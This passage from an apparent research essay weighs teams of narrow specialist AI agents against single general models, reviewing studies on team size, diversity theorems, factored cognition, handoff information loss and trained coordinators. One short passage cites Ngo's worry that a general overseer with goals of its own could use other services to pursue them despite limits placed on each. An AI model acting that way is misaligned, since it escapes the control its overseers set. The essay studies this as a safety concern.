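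Scientists also differ in what they know. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'" (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by training for longer, or by learning a narrower field and teaming up with others who know the rest. Jones found signs of both in patent records. Over time, inventors were older at their first patent, moved between fields less often and worked in larger teams.

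This is good evidence that specialised teams suit humans. But people specialise partly because they have one lifetime, read slowly and can't copy what a colleague knows. These limits mostly don't apply to language models. A model's training can include more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and developers can copy the trained model as often as they like. AI systems may have other reasons to specialise, such as cost.

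### Large teams and small ones

If adding specialists always helped, one might expect the largest teams to produce the most original science. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, found nearly the opposite in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They used a *disruption index*, which depends on how later papers cite a given paper:

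DI = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Here N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite only its references. The score is close to 1 if later papers cite the paper instead of its references, and close to −1 if they always cite both. Important work can also score low. A paper on Bose–Einstein condensation that helped to win a Nobel Prize does so because it realised a possibility that others had already proposed.

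*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version with a somewhat smaller dataset, reports that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared each scientist's work across teams of different sizes and controlled for subject.

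The same preprint also reports how surprising each paper's combination of cited journals was, which bears more directly on breadth. The benefit of a larger team levelled off at eight to ten members and then reversed. This qualifies the common claim that large teams are good at linking distant fields. The researchers suggest that a combination of distant ideas is more likely to be published when a few people have experience of both than when that experience is spread across many.

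The main finding is now in serious doubt. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer reference list tends to lower the index automatically, because later papers are more likely to cite something on the list. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also scored each of 47 million papers against one of its references at a time and averaged the scores. On this measure, the mean rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

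Lin, Li and Wu (2025) had already answered an earlier criticism of this kind in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. After controlling for the number of references, they found that large teams looked more disruptive over a citation window of about five years, but small teams regained their advantage over ten years or more. They attributed this to small teams' papers taking longer to attract attention. But Huang and Xie's reversal appeared in every citation window they tried, from two years to no limit.

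The new measure also has a problem, because it tends to give higher scores to work with more citations. Suppose a tenth of the papers citing some work also cite a certain reference, and 200 other papers cite only the reference. If the work has 1,000 citations, its score against that reference is (900 − 100) / 1,200, or 0.67. If it has 20 citations, the score is (18 − 2) / 220, or 0.07. Larger teams get somewhat more citations, so this bias may explain part of their lead. The bias also weakens Huang and Xie's main check on the measure, that it gives high scores to prize-winning papers. Neither side has shown that adding people makes research more or less original, and Huang and Xie explicitly make no causal claim.

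### Diverse groups and the best individuals

A different argument for teams comes from mathematics. In 2004, Hong and Page proved a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability", in a paper called *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and a single best solution x\*. A problem solver, or agent, is a rule φ that takes any starting solution x and returns one at least as good, φ(x). Running the same agent again achieves nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). Agents take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. There are three further assumptions:

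- Every agent fails to reach x\* from at least one starting point.
- At every solution other than x\*, at least one agent can find an improvement.
- One agent has a higher average result than any other.

The theorem concerns groups of agents drawn at random from this collection, with repeats allowed. It states that, for suitable group sizes, a random group will do better than a same-sized group of the best agents from a much larger draw. If that larger draw is big enough, the group of best agents consists entirely of copies of the single best agent, which sometimes gets stuck. A big enough random group contains every kind of agent, so at least one can always improve on the current solution until the group reaches x\*.

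The mathematician Abigail Thompson thought the theorem did little more than restate its assumptions. Her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) illustrates the proof with a die whose faces stand for six agents. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six agents, and 10,000 rolls will almost certainly include the best agent at least fifty times. The theorem then compares a group that includes the best agent and the other five with fifty copies of the best agent. Thompson also objected to the assumption that copies can't divide the work. Ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, but ten people probably wouldn't. She also showed that the published theorem fails unless every solution has a different value.

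Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which Thompson reproduced. In it, 2,000 points with random values are arranged in a circle. Each agent has a list of three different jumps, each between 1 and 20 places long. It tries the jumps in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the jumps leads to one. Ten random agents working together beat the ten best of the 6,840 possible agents.

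Thompson's lists of agents show why. Three of her ten best agents use the same three jumps (6, 10 and 17) in different orders, so where one gets stuck, the others do too. As a group, the ten best use only ten different jumps, while her ten random agents use nineteen of the possible twenty. A group stops only when none of its jumps leads anywhere higher, so the random group stops only at a point at least as high as the nineteen others it can jump to.

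Thompson credited randomness rather than diversity, because groups with the maximum score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than a typical random group. But that measure treats the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, even though agents using them get stuck in the same places. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the diversity explanation and concludes that researchers should be clearer about how they measure diversity. Another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects Thompson's criticisms of the theorem as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, but describes her discussion of randomisation as valuable.

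Singer seems right about the simulation, since the random group did better by having a wider range of jumps. The implications for real teams are much less clear. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

The theorem assumes that some agent can always improve on the current solution, but it is disputed whether a fixed set of narrow AI systems could do that on an unfamiliar problem. It also assumes that the agents always know whether a new solution is better, which researchers often don't. Experiments with human groups in *The more the merrier?* suggest that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems when it is hard to show that an answer is right.

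### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people voted on the team's moves, with about a day to choose each one. Kasparov won after 62 moves and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

For most of the game, the World's voters chose the moves recommended by Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old American, so the quality of their play did not come from averaging 50,000 opinions. Krush was one of four young players who recommended moves, and she gradually became the World's main analyst. She worked through the possibilities with strong players on a public discussion board and with a group of Russian grandmasters, and published the results.

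Chess analysis is easy to divide in this way. One person can examine a line of play for several hours and report that it loses a pawn, and someone else can check the report. The voters also followed their best analyst, which teams of AI agents often fail to do. Krush understood how the separate findings affected the whole position, so the game is better evidence for the value of a strong coordinator with many helpers than for the wisdom of a crowd.

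### When each person sees only a small part

The research organisation Ought tested a much more extreme division of work. It studied *factored cognition*, the idea that a group might do complex thinking even if each person sees only a small part of the problem. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment on arguments about film reviews.

An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A different expert chose quotations to rebut the argument. Some judges saw only the main claim and its subclaims, and others saw only one subclaim and its quotations. None saw the full review. Each judge estimated how likely their claim was to be true. The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

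For comparison, other judges saw the main claim alone, or the claim with a few quotations and no subclaims. The researchers collected 2,722 judgments and looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while letting few false ones through:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
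| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| An argument split into steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The split arguments conveyed some information but did not clearly do better than the simpler version with quotations. The researchers chose the settings after seeing the data, and with two other settings, the accuracy for split arguments fell to 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the researchers called the method "brittle".

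Their account of the mistakes is more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which sounded convincing. The review made clear elsewhere that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but these clues were scattered, and a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may convey admiration over a whole paragraph without any single sentence showing it. The review was not what Simon called "nearly decomposable", because the meaning of one sentence depended on many others.

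Ought thought that larger arguments and better rebuttals would help, and this experiment doesn't rule that out. The study was small, and Ought employees wrote both the claims and the supporting arguments. The test was also easy in one respect, because the people who built the arguments had read the whole review and the judges only had to check reasoning that someone else had already divided up.

The judges were ordinary people with full human intelligence, but they still struggled when they saw only a fragment. This is evidence that small contexts can cause trouble even for general components. It provides no evidence about how narrow specialists would do if they could see everything.

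### Could short-lived workers replace Ramanujan?

Some researchers hope that a deep enough tree of such workers could match one person thinking for a very long time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an idealised version called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In HCH, a person has a little time to answer a question and may pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who can do the same.

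Alex Zhu challenged this idea with the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* describes a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction nested inside another) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length.

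A tree of workers could easily solve the original puzzle. The condition is the same as x² = n(n + 1)/2, so the person at the top could give each of 451 workers one value of n and ask whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. One of them would report that n = 288 works, with x = 204.

None of those workers would have any reason to think of a continued fraction. To get there, one can rewrite the condition as

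(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

This makes (2n + 1)/(2x) very close to the square root of 2. The continued fraction for that root gives a series of close approximations, and every second one solves the puzzle. For example, 17/12 gives n = 8 and x = 6, and 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204. Each step is simple enough to hand to somebody else. The hard part is thinking to rewrite the problem this way, and Ramanujan said he knew the form of the answer as soon as he heard the question.

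Zhu guessed that the tree would have to work out how a mind like Ramanujan's works and then reproduce its reasoning, which might take vastly more computation than the original thinking. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* replied that Ramanujan's thinking was probably not so different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so if the tree could imitate today's best mathematicians, it should be able to imitate him.

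That seems a reasonable answer to the idea that Ramanujan was a special case, but not to the worry about short-lived workers. The best mathematicians also rely on intuitions that they built up over years and can't fully write down. If every worker in the tree is a copy of such a person, each already has those intuitions, but ordinary people with fifteen minutes each would lack them, and it is an open question whether enough written notes could make up for that.

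### A human specialist is a generalist with extra training

Suppose a metallurgist who suspects hydrogen in the cracked alloy sends a sample to a colleague for measurement, and the colleague sees scorch marks along one edge. Whoever cut the sample let it get hot, and heat can drive hydrogen out of metal. Nobody asked about the cutting, but the colleague asks the metallurgist for a fresh sample. A narrow system that takes in a sample and returns a number would have correctly reported that the sample contained almost no hydrogen, and the team might then have dropped the right explanation.

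Preventing this mistake took more than training in measuring hydrogen. The colleague also had to understand why somebody wanted the measurement, imagine what might have happened to the sample, and realise that an accurate answer could mislead. People bring these abilities to every specialised job. They can also interpret a vague request, learn part of a neighbouring field when a project needs it, and tell when a problem is beyond them.

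This also limits what we can conclude from Kilov's examples of experts whose skills don't transfer, because those experts still have general abilities that a narrow AI system would lack. A neurologist may be poor at diagnosing heart disease, but can usually recognise that a patient's problem might be the heart, explain the symptoms to a cardiologist and understand the reply.

Human science therefore shows that many general intelligences, each with specialist training, can achieve far more than one. This is strong evidence for using many components, and it may well apply to teams of general AI models, but it isn't evidence that the components could be narrow.

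Better evidence would come from projects in which people used almost none of their general ability. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised such a project in the 1790s to produce enormous mathematical tables. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and a second group turned them into instructions. Several dozen people, some of them reportedly former hairdressers, then did nothing but add and subtract. Narrow components would have been enough for this last job, and Charles Babbage later designed a machine to do it, though it still needed people to choose the formulas.

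## What is lost when agents hand work to each other

De Prony's workers could add and subtract correctly without knowing what the tables were for, because their instructions contained everything the sums required. The premise about handoffs is that open-ended work is different, because a message from one agent to another will leave out things the later work needs. Some researchers have used a theorem from information theory to argue that a single agent should therefore match or beat any team. Others have proved that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how models handle long contexts and how much computation each side may use.

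### Why a message cannot add information

Suppose an alloy cracked because of hydrogen or one of three other causes, all four equally likely, and the laboratory's record shows which. One agent reads the record and tells a second agent only whether the cause was hydrogen. The first agent can always name the cause, but the second must guess among the other three whenever it wasn't hydrogen, so it is right only half the time.

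*Mutual information*, written I(Y; X), measures how much seeing X reduces your uncertainty about Y on average. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely causes have 2 bits of uncertainty. The record removes all 2 bits, while the message about hydrogen removes 0.81 and leaves 1.19.

The *data processing inequality* is the theorem that such a message can never contain more information than the record. If an agent writes the message M using only the record C, then for any unknown Y,

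I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Having the record can't be a disadvantage, because anyone who has it could write the same message and then do whatever the message's recipient does. Reducing the record to a message is an example of *garbling*, which means degrading a signal. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes the general principle that garbling cannot raise the expected payoff of any decision if the decision maker uses the signal as well as possible.

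Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the inequality to language models in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. In their version, Y is the correct answer, C is everything in a single agent's context, and M is the set of messages that agents in a team send each other. If the single agent makes perfect use of its context, its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

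That condition matters because the theorem concerns the amount of information and doesn't account for how hard it is to use. If you multiply two very large primes and show me the product, I have all the information I need to find the primes, but I almost certainly can't find them. A message naming them would add no information but would still be very useful to me. The theorem also implies that a model can't gain information about the answer by reasoning from what it already has, yet models often answer better after reasoning. So the theorem shows that a team has no advantage in the information it has, but leaves open whether the team could use that information better.

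### An experiment with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela therefore compared real systems on *multi-hop* questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Answering these questions requires a chain of several facts. They tested two open models, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, along with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system could use between 100 and 10,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) for its intermediate reasoning, and a team had to share the same total among its members.

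In the sequential team, a planner split the question into ordered steps, each worker did one step and passed on its result, and a final agent combined the results. In the debate team, two agents answered separately and criticised each other before a third agent gave the final answer. The ensemble collected several independent answers, and a judge chose one. Two other designs gave the workers parallel subtasks or different roles. The table gives average accuracy across the four models and both sets of questions.

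| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the best average at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for any of the systems to reason usefully. At 10,000 tokens, debate and the ensemble came within a percentage point of it, but the sequential team was still about four points behind. The sequential team is the fairest test of handoffs because it works through the question in order, as the single agent does, but its agents pass messages between steps.

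Some of the sequential team's mistakes seem to happen when an answer is lost between agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the team got wrong. In 23 of them, the team had written the right answer somewhere in its reasoning but didn't keep it. The single agent also lost the right answer this way in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

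Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, was an exception to the averages. With it, debate beat the plain single agent on MuSiQue at every budget, for instance by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. A difference in how much text each setup wrote may explain much of this gap. The budget was only a ceiling, and in a single call the Gemini models' visible reasoning stopped well short of it. A team made several calls and wrote more in total. When the researchers told the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering, its accuracy at 5,000 tokens rose to 45.5%.

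A sequential team can also overtake a single agent that can't use its context well. In a separate test with Qwen3-30B, Tran and Kiela randomly replaced part of the context with blank symbols or random tokens. The single agent did better with 30% of the tokens replaced, but the team did better with 70% replaced. Deleting tokens did not produce a clear reversal, and the single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added. If both systems received the same damaged text, as the set-up suggests, the team's advantage at 70% must have come from making better use of the information that survived.

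### A central decision maker who sees everything

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, reach a similar conclusion for networks of agents that delegate decisions. As Anchan and Sen describe the theorem, if the agents receive no new information from outside, their network can't do better than a central decision maker who sees everything they see and reasons perfectly from it. Ao and colleagues also measure the loss. If you score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, the average cost of replacing the full history H with a message M is

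I(Y; H | M)

This is the information about the answer Y that is in the history but missing from the message. In the alloy example, it is the 1.19 bits that the second agent never receives. The loss is zero if the message keeps all the history's information about Y, as the disk positions did in the million-step Towers of Hanoi run.

The condition about outside information limits what the theorem can show about science, since research agents search the literature and run experiments. A team that does this can beat a central agent that can't. But if the central agent could run the same searches and experiments and read all the results, it would again do at least as well as the team.

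But no real agent can read without limit. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar theorem and calls it a "sanity check" rather than an endorsement of central control. Hierarchies are needed only if some constraint makes it impractical for one agent to see everything. In that paper, the main constraint is context size.

A message also looks less harmful if its recipient can go back to the original record. Ao and colleagues study this case in the revised version of their paper and find that the best message for answering immediately can be very bad for finishing the job later. For example, an agent might inspect a factory with ten ordinary machines, each equally likely to be free or busy, and one spare machine that could be in any of 1,024 rooms. The agent can send only a ten-bit note, which can hold the status of all ten ordinary machines or the spare's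 room number, but not both. Later, there is a 95% chance that somebody asks whether a particular ordinary machine is free, and a 5% chance that they need the spare.

| What the note contains | Chance that the note alone gives a wrong answer | Most checks needed later | Average checks needed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the ten machines | 5% | 1,023 | about 26 |
| Room number of the spare | 47.5% | 1 | 0.95 |

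The first note is far better when judged by how often it answers the question on its own. The second is much better if the recipient has to finish every job correctly and must check one machine or room at a time. If the recipient can easily reread the full inspection record, the first note does little harm. This is a good reason for a team to keep its complete records as well as the summaries. In open-ended research, though, the recipient still has to notice that the summary omits something.

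### The opposite result, and what it leaves out

Tang and colleagues, whose work Anchan and Sen summarise, proved that a team's relative advantage over a single agent grows with the number of steps in a task and has no upper limit. Suppose a single agent completes each step correctly with probability σ. It completes all d steps with probability σ^d. In the team, N agents attempt every step independently, and a selector picks the right answer with probability r whenever at least one of them has found it. The team's chance of success is then

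[r(1 − (1 − σ)^N)]^d

For example, let σ be 0.9, N be 3 and r be 0.98. Each step then succeeds 90% of the time for the single agent and about 98% of the time for the team. The chance of completing all 10 steps of a task is 35% for the single agent and 81% for the team. With 50 steps, the chances fall to 0.5% and 35%, so the team's advantage grows from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 67.

The mathematics is right, but the team makes three attempts at each step while the single agent makes one. The formula doesn't require the attempts to come from different agents, so one agent that tried each step three times and used the same selector would do equally well. The model also leaves out any losses from handoffs and any drop in the single agent's accuracy as its context fills up. The theorem therefore supports making repeated attempts, but not dividing the work.

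### Copies that make the same mistakes

The formula overstates the benefit even of repeated attempts because, like the voting in the Towers of Hanoi run, it relies on errors being independent. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to get the same questions wrong.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a simple model in which all the copies succeed or fail together with probability ρ, and otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, below one half, adding voters removes almost all the independent errors but doesn't affect the shared ones, so the error rate of a majority vote can't fall below ρε. With ε at 5.5% and ρ at 0.12, this minimum is about 0.7%.

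The correlation between two copies doesn't fully determine the floor. With the same 5.5% error rate and correlation of 0.12, the floor could be as high as 3.1% if the failures were concentrated on a few questions that most copies get wrong. A single agent that thinks for longer also has a floor, which is the error rate that remains however long it thinks. If many copies and the single agent get the same budget, the approach with the lower floor eventually makes fewer errors as that budget grows.

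This is one reason to prefer components that differ. According to Anchan and Sen, Yang and colleagues found that adding copies of one model soon stops helping, while mixing different models continues to help. Specialists trained separately might share fewer mistakes, but each must be able to attempt the question. Two general models from different developers could both attempt it and might also share fewer mistakes.

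### When errors rise with context

Tang and colleagues, like the defenders of a single agent, assumed that an agent works as accurately with a long context as with a short one. Anchan and Sen drop this assumption, so a single agent does better than several only if the losses at handoffs outweigh the errors from a growing context.

Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, handling one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. They measure errors by *log-loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of success. Log-losses are convenient because they add up across steps, and a small one is nearly equal to the chance of failure, so a log-loss of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of failing. With c tokens of context, the log-loss of a step is

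g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

The first transaction has a log-loss of 0.009, or about a 1% chance of error. By the hundredth, the agent has 41,000 tokens in its context and a 19% chance of error. Adding up the log-losses over L transactions gives

0.007L + 0.001L(L + 1)

The second term grows with the square of the number of transactions, so it soon dominates. For 20 transactions, the total is 0.56 and the chance of a perfect ledger is e^(−0.56), or 57%. For 100, the total is 10.8 and the chance is 0.002%.

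Now suppose that a new agent takes over after every five transactions, starting from a 300-token summary, and that each handoff adds 0.02 to the log-loss. The first agent's log-loss is 0.065. Each later agent's is 0.0725, because its context also includes the summary, or 0.0925 with the handoff. Twenty transactions need four agents, so the total is 0.065 + 3 × 0.0925, or 0.3425. A hundred transactions need twenty agents, for a total of 1.8225. The team therefore succeeds 71% of the time on the shorter ledger and 16% of the time on the longer one.

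| Arrangement | 20 transactions | 100 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent throughout | 57% | 0.002% |
| New agent every 20 transactions | 57% | 5% |
| New agent every 5 transactions | 71% | 16% |
| New agent for every transaction | 56% | 5% |

Splitting work too finely can add more loss through handoffs than it saves through shorter contexts. Starting a new agent for every transaction keeps each context as short as possible but requires 99 handoffs on the longer ledger. On long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is approximately √(2h/a), where h is the log-loss from each handoff and a is the extra log-loss that each step adds to the next one. Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. If each handoff adds more log-loss, each agent should do more steps before passing the work on.

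The team's advantage disappears if an agent's accuracy doesn't depend on how much it has read. If every step has a log-loss of 0.009, a single agent succeeds 84% of the time on 20 transactions and 41% of the time on 100. Replacing the agent every five transactions lowers these figures to 79% and 28%, because each handoff adds a log-loss of 0.02 and the errors per step stay the same. The same reasoning holds for any length of task and any number of steps per agent, because the team has all the single agent's errors plus the losses from handoffs. Tran and Kiela reached this conclusion under nearly the same assumption.

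The result is also quite sensitive to how often handoffs ruin the work. On the 20-transaction ledger, the five-step team loses its advantage if each handoff has about a 9% chance of doing so. That rate would be high for a ledger, where everybody knows that the balance matters, but it seems low for a research project in which nobody knows yet which observations matter.

### Testing the ledger model

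The numbers above are illustrative. Anchan and Sen then measured the real ones with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They generated ledgers of deposits, withdrawals and fees. Some later entries cancelled or released an earlier amount but gave only its reference number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the handoff note. They padded each transaction with irrelevant text to about 400 tokens.

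The error rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. In separate runs, the researchers measured how often agents failed when they continued from a note instead of the full history. They used the two measurements to predict how often a single agent and a team of five-step agents would complete a ledger, and compared the predictions with results on 100 ledgers of each length. They left out percentage fees, which are wrong whenever an earlier mistake has changed the balance.

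| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team did better than the single agent at every length, and also when the researchers counted only exactly correct final balances. At 100 transactions, the team got the balance exactly right on 10% of the ledgers, while the single agent never did.

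This is good evidence that a filling context can do more damage than handoffs, but it is a weaker test of the whole model. The model predicted that a single agent would do better on ledgers with fewer than 10 transactions, but the researchers didn't test any that short. Their estimate of the loss from a handoff was also very uncertain (0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18), so the good predictions came mostly from the error rates. They also made some analysis choices only after all the runs were complete.

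The budgets were not quite equal, because the notes came on top of the allowance for each step. At 20 transactions, the team generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100 transactions, the two generated about the same number, but the team read only a tenth as much text, because the single agent reread its whole history at every step.

The handoffs were unusually easy to design because the researchers knew that cancellations and releases referred to entries between 3 and 12 steps back. They told each agent to record the balance, the amounts still on hold and the last 12 transactions. A metallurgist handing over a half-finished investigation has no such rule for deciding what to record.

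Whether a long context is a reason to divide work depends on the task and on what counts as an error. In an earlier trial with the same model, researchers put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose in front of arithmetic problems. Wrong answers barely increased, from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the model more often failed to put the answer on a separate line as instructed, from never with the shortest context to 25.5% of the time with the longest. Dividing the work would therefore make sense if a program could only read answers in the right format, but not if only the arithmetic mattered.

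Better long-context models should move the crossover to longer tasks, as Anchan and Sen predict. Their figures for a small model therefore aren't a reliable guide to where the crossover falls for the best current models. But a better model might also write better notes, which would move the crossover toward shorter tasks.

### Automatic teams and a team that an expert designed

Jwalapuram and colleagues compared both kinds of team, and Anchan and Sen describe their results. Six automated frameworks, which set up a team for a task without human help, did worse in almost every comparison than *self-consistency*, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. Self-consistency often cost less than a tenth as much. Many of the frameworks did little more than collect several answers themselves.

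*PACE* (2026) pools results from many such studies and finds the same tendency. In 360 comparisons, multi-agent systems scored an average of 0.051 lower than repeated sampling from one model, and they scored higher only 24% of the time. Leaving out one very large study reduces the average gap to 0.038. In the 114 comparisons that controlled for thinking tokens or the number of rounds, the average gap was only 0.012. The evidence suggests that a typical team is a slightly worse use of computation than repeated attempts by one model, at least on the tasks that researchers usually test.

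On one task in the study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, however, a team of agents did much better than self-consistency. The task was to calculate results for several investors whose transactions were scattered through long tables of prices. Each investor's transactions had to be processed in order, but independently of the other investors'. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57.0 with self-consistency. An expert then designed a team in which some agents extracted one investor's transactions, others did the calculations, and a fixed program controlled the order of work. This raised the score to 96.5, while the cost rose only from $478 to $555. The automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on this task and cost two to five times as much as self-consistency.

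Anchan and Sen think the expert's team did so well because each agent had a short context and no longer had to deal with the full table. This is plausible, but the expert also supplied a correct method and a program to enforce it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter context. The design also didn't help every model. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1 to 36.1, but GPT-4o only from 22.1 to 22.6. Dividing the work doesn't solve the problem if a model often fails even at the small pieces.

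The handoffs did almost no harm because the investors were independent, which the expert had recognized. The team did better than a single agent mostly because of how the expert had divided the task, which required understanding the whole task. The automated frameworks also used teams but gained little from them.

### Single agents hand off too

A single agent that works for long enough also has to shorten its history, either because it runs out of room or, earlier, to avoid the errors that come with a full context. It writes a summary and continues from that. In Anchan and Sen's model, the loss is exactly the same as when a new agent on a team takes over. They cite Sun and colleagues, who let a single agent replace the details of finished subtasks with summaries. Even the investor task doesn't strictly need several agents, since one agent could clear its context after each investor.

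*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared 260 configurations of agents, describes a single agent's advantage as a unified memory in which every step can draw on all the earlier ones. This is true only while the history fits in the context and the model can use it well. On a project that runs for months, a single agent has to pass summaries to itself, much as agents in a team pass summaries to each other. Summarising loses information in both cases, which is a serious problem but not a general reason to prefer the single agent.

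In these models and experiments, every agent is also equally general. A team of general copies can hand over at whatever interval gives the best chance of success, which in the ledger example is about every five steps, but narrow specialists have to hand over whenever the work leaves their field. Suppose that the kind of work changed at every step of a 100-step task and that each of the 99 handoffs multiplied the chance of success by e^(−0.02), a loss of about 2%. Even if the specialists never made a mistake in their own fields, they would finish only e^(−1.98), or 14%, of such tasks correctly. General copies that each did five steps would finish 16% correctly, even with their ordinary errors.

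If the kind of work changed only every five steps, the specialists would need no more handoffs than the copies, and they would outperform the copies if they were more accurate in their own fields. This assumes that handoffs between specialists lose no more information than handoffs between copies. They might well lose more, because the writer of a note would have to anticipate what somebody in another field will need to know.

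## Whether the coordinator must itself be general

A coordinator could reduce these losses by reading each note and asking for whatever the next specialist will need, but only if it understood something of both fields. The premise about the coordinator is that it needs this kind of breadth for all of its work, including dividing the task and joining the results. If so, a team of narrow specialists still depends on general ability, which its designers have only moved into the coordinator.

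### The relocation argument

Suppose a coordinator has a hundred narrow systems and must find out why a new alloy cracks. To divide the work, it must estimate roughly what each kind of test could reveal about a crack. If a hydrogen reading comes back low, the coordinator must consider whether somebody overheated the sample. If every reading looks normal, it must consider whether it has been ordering the wrong tests. Each judgement draws on knowledge from outside any one specialist's field. A coordinator that could make such judgements about a cracked alloy and then about a failed vaccine would be hard to tell apart from a general model.

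Ngo also raised a safety concern in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. Developers would probably need to train such an overseer on tasks of any length. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them, even if people had carefully limited each one.

The argument is persuasive about which judgements a system needs, but it doesn't show that one component has to make all of them. A worker could do the planning, a test program could reject bad results, and a person could have divided up the work in advance. To test the premise, we have to look at who or what makes each judgement in real systems.

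### A general model that calls narrow tools

In the simplest arrangement, only the coordinator is general. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such system, TaskMatrix.AI, in which a general model outlines a solution and matches some parts of it to specialised systems.

Narrow tools can help a general model a great deal. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave several models web search and a program for running code, then tested them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. The tools raised GPT-5's score from 23.4% to 35.1%, but raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, only from 3.2% to 4.7%. Giving tools to a general model still relies on that model, so it doesn't show that narrow systems can match one.

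### Small trained coordinators

Coordinators that are far less capable than the models they direct pose a more serious challenge. Researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI built two such coordinators in 2025, and Su and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, built a third.

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the smallest coordinator. This coordinator reads the question and the conversation so far, but the system discards any text it writes. Instead, a layer of about 10,000 parameters uses the coordinator's internal state to choose which of seven models to call next and whether that model should plan, do the work or check it. The process stops when a checking model accepts the answer or after a fixed number of turns. The researchers trained the coordinator by generating random variations of its parameters, scoring each on real questions and combining the best.

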